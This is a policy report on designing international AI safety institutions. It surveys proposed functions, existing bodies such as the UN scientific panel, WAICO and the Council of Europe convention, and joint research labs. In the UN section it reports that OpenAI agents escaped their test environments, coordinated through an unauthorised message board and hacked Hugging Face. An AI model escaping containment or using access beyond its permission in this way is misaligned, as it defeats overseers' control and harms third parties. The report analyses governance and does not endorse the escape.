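# Designing new international institutions for AI safety, and why those best placed to build them may not

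## What would an international AI institution do, and why propose one?

An international AI institution is a body through which several states would manage artificial intelligence (AI) together. Depending on its design, it might study the risks of AI, set rules for developers, inspect them, or help poorer countries use the technology. Academics had proposed such bodies by 2013, but sustained discussion began in 2023, after ChatGPT drew politicians' attention to AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), more than twenty leaders and ministers asked United Nations members in September 2026 to "explore creating an international institution".

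### Frontier AI and why it crosses borders

The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer, whereas a specialised one might only read X-rays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. The frontier also moves quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) accordingly defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for model size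 or training computation. Anyone drafting an agreement has to decide whether it should cover systems that reach a fixed level of danger or whichever systems are newest.

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and people can use it from anywhere with an internet connection. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A criminal in one country might use a model from a second to attack hospital computers in a third. Because harm can cross borders in this way, Ho and colleagues think that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

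The benefits of safety research also cross borders. If researchers in one country find a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, developers everywhere can use it without taking anything away from the discoverers. Economists call this a public good. Everyone can wait for someone else to pay for a public good, and Ho and colleagues suggest that safety research may therefore receive too little money by default. Access to the technology is a separate problem. Companies may have little commercial reason to build systems for smaller languages or to set prices that poor countries can afford, and they may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

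Competition is another reason to propose an institution. Suppose two rival states would both prefer that all developers test new models for months before release. If only one state requires the tests, its companies may lose customers and its armed forces may lose an advantage. If its rival does require them, a state can gain by skipping its own. Each state therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the other does, and both may end up with less testing than either wanted. Companies face a similar pressure, and can also move to countries with looser rules. An institution could help if it let each side see that the other was keeping to the same standard. The argument doesn't apply to a government that thinks the danger is small or that it can win outright, because that government would rather go first than have both sides slow down to test.

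A new organisation may not be necessary. The 2023 literature review *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, describes several alternatives. One powerful jurisdiction can regulate alone and let its rules spread, as happens when companies apply European Union rules worldwide, or it can restrict exports of the chips that AI needs. States can also apply existing international law to AI, or give existing organisations new tasks. The review focuses on new institutions because they might be better suited to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI. But Maas and Villalobos warn that governments have come to favour extending old norms and institutions over founding new ones, and that the United States in particular has shifted towards non-binding agreements.

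### What states can commit themselves to

The legal form of an agreement determines much of what a state must do afterwards. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that dislikes the terms can stay out. A treaty doesn't need an organisation to support it. Maas and Villalobos note that some treaties mainly set shared expectations, which each party has a reason to meet as long as the others do.

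An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body that states create by agreement, with members, organs, staff and a budget. Its founding text sets out its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers, which vary widely between organisations. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted binding rules on trade. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes assessments, which do not oblige any government to cut emissions. Some treaties have only a small secretariat, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. "Creating an institution" can therefore mean anything from employing a few officials to organise meetings to giving inspectors a right of entry.

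Informal networks, such as the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, have no founding treaty. Their members can act quickly because no parliament has to ratify anything, and a member that ignores a joint statement breaks no law. A summit is looser still, a single meeting that usually ends in a declaration. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts what followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Governments set up AI safety institutes on several continents. Within two years, the British and American institutes had been renamed, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Governments had taken on no obligations that would have prevented these changes.

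Non-binding agreements are still worth considering. Chesterman points out that human rights norms grew in large part from a deliberate decision to seek wide participation first and deep obligations later. Binding treaties also have limits, because they normally oblige states and reach companies only when those states pass and enforce laws. A similar gap between states and companies appears in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Governments committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

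### Seven functions

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for AI institutions and sorted them by what the institution would do. They found seven functions, all with precedents in other fields.

The IPCC builds scientific consensus by having experts assess research, so that governments can start from the same facts. Some critics doubt that AI is ready for such a panel. They note that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and that researchers who study digital technology often can't get the data they need. Other institutions build political consensus and set norms, helping governments agree on what to do about the facts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, does this through its non-binding AI principles. A larger membership makes agreement slower and may weaken it, but a group that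 excludes China could produce rules with little effect where they matter.

Policy coordination means aligning national rules, often through common standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, sets aviation standards and monitors whether national authorities adopt them. Enforcement aims to stop dangerous production or use, with tools such as bans, licences, export controls and inspections. The familiar example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. An "IAEA for AI" is one of the most common proposals in the literature. Much of the criticism concerns the comparison, because the safeguards used for nuclear material do not suit AI systems well.

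Emergency response means warning others and coordinating their response, as the World Health Organization does when it declares an international public health emergency. For AI, this might mean an alert about a model that attackers have begun to exploit, though the alert may come too late if thousands of people already have copies. In joint research, countries pool money and scientists, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. The last function is distributing benefits. Gavi, a partnership of governments and private bodies, helps supply vaccines to low-income countries, and an AI counterpart could offer cheap access to models. It would have to account for the risk that a system good at designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons.

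### Four possible bodies

In a summary for the AI company Google DeepMind, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) cautioned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. On this view, it makes sense to ask first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions they call for, and only then which organisation could perform them. The paper by Ho and colleagues, published in July 2023, lists eight functions and divides them among four bodies. Maas and Villalobos discuss the paper in a review that appeared shortly afterwards.

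| Proposed body | What it would do | Model organisations | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Thin research on future risks; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards and help states apply them; possibly monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Getting states to take part; keeping up with the technology; deciding which systems to cover |
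| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology; users' lack of skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN, ITER (nuclear fusion) | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

The bodies could merge. For example, a commission might run its own research, and the proposed AI Safety Project might come to represent expert opinion. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best, and they do not propose a separate body for emergency response.

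The scheme matches eight functions to the purposes they serve. One purpose is to manage geopolitical risk, including the pressure on rival states to hurry. Only two functions, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, receive a plain "yes" for that purpose. Developing frontier AI jointly and distributing access to it receive a "maybe". Safety research, expert consensus, standards and help with applying them receive a "no". If that is right, a body could publish excellent science and sensible standards and still have little effect on the race between states.

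The two functions that address the race, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, are also the hardest to agree on. Ho and colleagues write that consensus becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and that governments may fear for their secrets or suspect others of cheating. In 2023 they could name no existing international effort to monitor compliance. For controlling inputs, they named the export restrictions that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China. Those restrictions involve some states using their power over another, rather than a common institution that binds them all.

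### Incumbents and the thesis

Much therefore depends on the incumbents, the actors that already hold power in the field. These are the leading AI states, the leading AI companies and existing international organisations.

The leading states are the United States and China. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models, so their managers often decide on safeguards and release dates. The panel found that most other countries depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

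Existing international organisations have a different kind of power, which comes from their mandates, staff and established relations with governments. Several were working on AI before the current proposals appeared. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted recommendations on AI ethics in 2021. A new institution could take over some of these organisations' work and perhaps some of their funding.

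Chesterman points out that many proposals for global governance of AI explain why humanity needs it but not why those who wield power would create it. This report tests a more specific claim, that the actors best able to build a strong institution may have the least reason to build one. Such an institution would need the chips, models and expertise that the leading states and companies control, and its rules would restrict them most. Leading states can instead use export controls or their own laws, and leading companies can test their models themselves and publish what they like. Countries with far less to give up have more to gain from shared rules, but they cannot supply what the institution would need.

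There are reasons to think that the states and companies best placed to build these institutions might do so. A catastrophic accident would hurt the leading states too, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of major powers. Staff at leading AI companies have also helped develop the idea of new institutions. Three of that paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two more had ties to OpenAI. But writing a proposal commits an employer to very little, and Chesterman finds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice.

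If the thesis is right, incumbents should be comfortable with scientific panels, voluntary standards and summits, but should resist inspections and binding limits on what they build. A leading state opening its data centres to foreign inspectors would be strong evidence against the thesis, as would a leading company continuing to support binding international rules after negotiators had specified the burdens those rules would place on it.

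## Which international AI bodies exist, and what powers do they have?

By December 2026, about ten international bodies, agreements and regular meetings dealt with AI. Their memberships and tasks overlap, and none has authority over the others, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. Most produce reports, principles or discussion, which incumbents can accept without giving up much. The Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties. The new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is also worth examining because its founder, China, is a leading AI state.

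### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies in a resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects (Pan, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy and seek consensus. The panel presents an annual report to the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027.

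Safety was only part of the resolution's purpose. Its stated aims were to support sustainable development and narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. Iraq's representative, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, asked for fair access to AI and a full part in deciding how it is governed. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, stressed how the new bodies could help developing countries.

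Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. They review existing research, and their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. In its preliminary report of July 2026, for example, the panel described how far computing power and model development are concentrated in two countries, but it could not prescribe a response for either country.

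The panel can also publish shorter briefs on urgent matters. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes one from September 2026 about an incident at the AI company OpenAI. The brief explained that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a route to losing human control, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The panel has no right to question a company's staff or examine its records, so it depends on companies disclosing such incidents, as OpenAI did with the escape.

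The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the American side argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese side presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. The Dialogue gives countries without AI companies a chance to question those that have them. Its co-chairs produce a non-binding summary, and it next meets in May 2027.

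The Security Council is the only UN organ that could impose rules on unwilling states. It can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out, and can back them with sanctions. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation explains that, on this reasoning, AI would fall within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

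The United States and China, the two leading AI states, are both permanent members of the UN Security Council, so either can veto its decisions. The Council can therefore use its powers only when both agree, although those powers would be most useful when one of them did not. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the September meeting that talks between countries must not turn into "global governance" of AI.

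### Reports, institutes and summits

Governments had already commissioned a separate scientific assessment outside the UN, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, together with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated people to advise the experts. The British government provides the secretariat. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

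Bengio's report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the UN panel also has to consider development and access. Neither makes policy recommendations. The two assessments could strengthen each other if their experts independently reached the same findings, but they could also let a reluctant government choose which to cite. The report is less secure than the panel because no treaty or UN resolution backs it, and it will last only as long as governments support it.

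AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, though some now use "security" or "standards" in their names. Ten governments and organisations launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

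The network has run joint tests of AI models and is the only existing international body that examines the technology directly. It has no founding treaty, relies on its members for staff and computers, and can't require a company to provide a model. Each institute has whatever access its own government has secured, and the federal process in the United States is voluntary, according to Biometric Update. If the institutes found a dangerous capability, they could tell the developer and publish a warning, but the network could not delay the model's release.

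Many countries would also have little to contribute to such tests. The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively strong in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An international network that relies on national institutes will share these weaknesses.

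The AI summits have drawn heads of government into the subject. After Bletchley Park, further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would regard a risk as intolerable. This is probably the summits' strongest achievement, because outsiders can now compare a company's actions with its promises. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses the agenda, so a topic that one government considers urgent may be dropped at the next meeting.

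### Principles, technical standards and a treaty

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. More than 40 governments have endorsed them, including some outside the organisation. In 2023 the G7 added a code of conduct for advanced AI developers through its Hiroshima process. In the code, the G7 asks companies to identify risks before and after release, report on what their systems can and cannot do, and protect their models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected answers to a questionnaire about how companies apply the code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among those that agreed to take part. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't visit the companies to verify them.

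Technical standards are more detailed. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) started a group, backed by 54 governments, to work out how people and AI agents can prove their identity online. Biometric Update reports that the ITU committee responsible for security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 within a year. Poorer countries also take part in the committee. At a meeting in June, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that the World Bank lends to or advises. A standard can specify what records an agent must keep or how an operator can suspend it, but governments decide who has to follow the standard, who checks and what the penalty is.

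One existing agreement does have legal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, finished the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). States outside Europe can join. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States among the signatories.

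A state that signs a treaty of this kind is not bound until it also ratifies it. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU signed in September 2024, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU formally join (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion*, 2025).

States that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and must give people a way to complain. For private companies, states can either apply the convention's duties or address the risks by other means. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also largely leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use. These exceptions matter a great deal for frontier AI. OpenAI's agents, for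 instance, escaped during a test, before any customer had the system.

Each party to the convention has to set up its own oversight and report to a conference of the parties, where governments discuss how the treaty is working. The conference has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. The convention is the strongest of these agreements in law, but its purpose is to protect people from harmful uses of AI, and it would do little to stop a company from building a dangerous system.

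### WAICO's founding and membership

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, but no other government formally joined until 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

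Caixin Global (2026) places WAICO outside the UN system, so its members, not the General Assembly, will decide how it develops. The agreement does refer to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* attributes the agreement to Russia, China and 27 other states, so the 29 signatories include China. The ministry's account could be read as meaning 30 signatures, because it wrote that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had signed for China, and then separately that representatives of 29 countries had signed.

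Regional counts also suggest that the 29 signatories include China. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, gives 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. The full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from Supercar Blondie, a website better known for cars, matches those figures, with China as one of the 12 Asian countries.

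| Region | The 29 original signatories of WAICO's founding agreement |
|---|---|
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

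More countries joined within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

None of WAICO's 29 original members belongs to the G7 or the EU, and China is the only one that leads in frontier AI. TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. But some members also take part in those frameworks. Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes, and Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention.

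On 6 November, the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement establishing WAICO (Beijing Daily, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to make the organisation operational (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). WAICO therefore had a founding text and a seat but was not yet fully operational.

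Russia's government also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records. The date the agreement takes effect is less certain. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian government's decree, so the date may apply only to the decree.

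### What WAICO can do

Official and press accounts describe WAICO's tasks in similar terms. Klerk.ru lists sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint scientific and educational projects, and helping industry and medicine use AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems compatible, and supporting open-source AI.

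WAICO's aims include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions", but neither of these accounts, nor the Chinese ministry's, mentions a power to test models, inspect developers or penalise members. From these three accounts, its strongest power appears to be agreeing common technical standards, which members might then write into their own laws or purchasing rules.

The same three accounts do not describe WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget, which will determine how much control China has. With equal votes and majority decisions, China would have one vote in 38. If votes depended on contributions, or if decisions needed unanimity, it could shape or block most of what WAICO did. China may have considerable influence in either case, because it hosts the organisation and is by far its most advanced AI power.

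Some of the money and help offered alongside WAICO comes directly from China. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, Caixin Global reports. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries. Other leaders sought benefits for their countries. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

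WAICO fits the claim that leading states will build international AI institutions when doing so requires little sacrifice, but counts against the simpler version of this report's thesis, that they refuse to build them at all. China went from a proposal to a signed agreement in less than a year and, judging by the published list of WAICO's tasks, didn't have to accept limits on its own companies. Common standards and support for open-source AI may even help those companies, many of which release open models, find users abroad.

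### The US-China incident channel

The United States does not belong to WAICO, and China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes. But after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American side calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

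Through the channel, one government could warn the other about a serious incident and try to prevent a dangerous reaction. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick, credible explanation could stop them from retaliating. The dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits more generally. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

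The summit left details of the US-China communication channel for AI incidents unsettled. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said the US and China would each first need a domestic system that required major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would probably also need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven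 cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

Bessent had said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The presidents met there on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but does not mention a session on AI. It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue.

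The same article describes a more developed channel, between the American and Chinese armed forces. They have written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, under a standing consultative agreement. Their officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, partly to review how well both sides had followed the rules. The AI channel has no published rules to review. Even when it works, one government will learn through it what has gone wrong in the other's country, but neither will have a say over what the other builds.

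### Guterres's request for a framework

Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a broader framework for managing the risks of AI that would include countries from all over the world. He said international oversight was necessary to keep humanity in control of the technology. A Secretary-General can propose such a framework and try to persuade governments to support it, but cannot make them negotiate.

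He had a more attentive audience than he would have had earlier. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years before. Governments could also discuss the September 2026 Call launched by Finland and Norway, and a plan from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. In a framework convention, states usually accept general duties first and negotiate detailed rules later. Balakrishnan wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting.

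The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Governments exchange views at informal meetings but do not adopt resolutions. To meet Guterres's deadline, they would have to agree on a text within about six months after the Dialogue.

That would be fast by the UN's recent standard. Its members agreed in principle to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue in September 2024. They needed 11 months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint the panel. The panel, which can't oblige anyone to do anything, published its preliminary report in July 2026, nearly two years after the initial agreement. A short declaration within a year looks feasible, but a treaty with inspections would need much more agreement than governments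 have shown so far.

### Where the gaps are

The table compares the existing bodies on six functions. Assessing means reviewing evidence about AI, and testing means examining models directly. Inspecting means checking, on site or in a company's records, whether a developer or state is following a rule. A dash means the function does not appear in the body's known mandate or activities.

| Body | Assess | Set standards | Test | Inspect | Enforce | Fund joint research |
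|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Annual reports and briefs | – | – | – | – | – |
| Global Dialogue | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| UN Security Council | – | – | – | – | General powers only, subject to veto | – |
| International AI Safety Report | Periodic reports | – | – | – | – | – |
| Network of AI safety institutes | – | Shared testing methods | Joint tests, with access that members arrange | – | – | – |
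| AI summits | – | Voluntary pledges | – | – | – | – |
| OECD and G7 | Policy analysis and company questionnaires | Non-binding principles and code | – | – | – | – |
| ITU | – | Voluntary technical standards | – | – | – | – |
| Council of Europe convention | – | Legal duties for states that ratify | – | – | – | – |
| WAICO | – | Planned technical standards | – | – | – | Planned joint projects, funding unclear |
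| US-China channel and dialogue | – | – | – | – | – | – |

No body in the table has the power to inspect, and the only enforcement power is one that either leading AI state can block. The Global Dialogue and the US-China arrangement have none of the listed powers, because they exist for governments to talk to each other. Several bodies already assess AI or write standards for it, so another institution with only those functions would add little.

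Governments have stronger powers. California and the EU place binding duties on developers of the most capable models. According to Biometric Update, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide for 18 days. None of the bodies in the table had the authority to review the evidence behind the US order.

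## How would states run AI safety research together?

No international AI body yet runs a safety laboratory. The nearest equivalent to joint research is the network of AI safety institutes, whose members have published three rounds of shared tests. States could go further and build a central laboratory, as European countries did for particle physics, or set up a joint developer that would build frontier systems as well as study them. Each step requires more from governments. A network needs staff and members willing to compare results. A laboratory also needs a large budget and access to companies' models. With a joint developer, governments might have to stop their own companies from competing with it.

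### CERN's founding and rules

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the usual model for a central laboratory. After the Second World War, no single European country could afford particle accelerators to match those in the United States. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO's general conference to support regional laboratories. Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The United States helped start the laboratory but didn't join, because it already led the field and didn't need it.

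The convention gives each member state one vote in CERN's governing council. Members pay in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays far more than Portugal but has the same vote. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them available, and it may not do military work.

These rules suit particle physics. Discoveries about particles rarely give one country an immediate military or commercial advantage, so members lose little by publishing them. CERN could also attract physicists with machines that nobody else had. But some of an AI safety laboratory's findings would be dangerous to publish, and it probably couldn't attract researchers in the same way, because the leading companies would have more computing power.

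An AI laboratory would also differ from CERN in how fast its costs grew. *Enhancing Invenio Digital Library With An External Relevance Ranking Engine* (2012), a study of CERN's document system, puts CERN's budget at more than one billion Swiss francs, and it has stayed at roughly that level. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank CFG, cites estimates that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, and says development costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If a model cost $1 billion in 2027 and that rate continued, its successor in 2029 would cost about $12 billion, far more than CERN spends in a year. A laboratory with CERN's budget could not stay at the frontier for long, though it could study models that others had trained.

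### The AI Safety Project and a "CERN for AI"

Ho and colleagues designed their AI Safety Project on that basis. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, and would obtain models through agreements with the leading developers. Its researchers would work on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Because opinions about AI risk vary around the world, Ho and colleagues expected the founders to be those already concerned, such as the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that more countries would accept the findings. The project would publish what it learned about safety, while members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

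The American government seems less likely to found a joint AI safety research institution than it did when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023. It has since voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which only reviews existing research.

The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than the Safety Project and covers a wider range of plans. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to the American academic Gary Marcus, who wanted generous funding for basic research, scientists from many disciplines and results the whole world could use. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), such a project might simply lend computing power to large research teams, or concentrate on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. It might also take over a significant part of frontier development, on the argument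 that safety and security are easier to ensure in one institution than in many. Governments could therefore agree to fund a "CERN for AI" while having different institutions in mind.

### Europe's frontier laboratory

European governments have come closest to building a joint AI laboratory. The European Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin the next month (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). France and Germany were its other main backers. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the laboratory was due to start in late March 2026. Separately, the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) set out a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model.

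The laboratory appears to have launched under a new name on 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that its first phase should bring together more than €1 billion in resources, roughly what CERN spends in a year. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, which would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously.

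A consortium of states will supply public computing power and own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Other states can join the consortium. EFAI's founders favour open science but also hope that new companies will come out of the research, and they have not decided how the laboratory will license its models. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes the seven countries' collaboration only as a way to foster start-ups. CERN's founders settled the question of publication in their convention. Until EFAI's founders do the same, outsiders can't know whether they will be able to use the laboratory's results.

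Safety is not obviously EFAI's main purpose. CFG had urged the planners to focus on models that people can understand and control, but the themes Libnanews lists are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. These put EFAI closer to Marcus's general laboratory than to the AI Safety Project. CFG also argued that Europe needed the initiative to avoid depending on American and Chinese suppliers. EFAI therefore shows that several states will pool resources for frontier AI, though partly to compete with the leading states.

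### A joint developer with a monopoly

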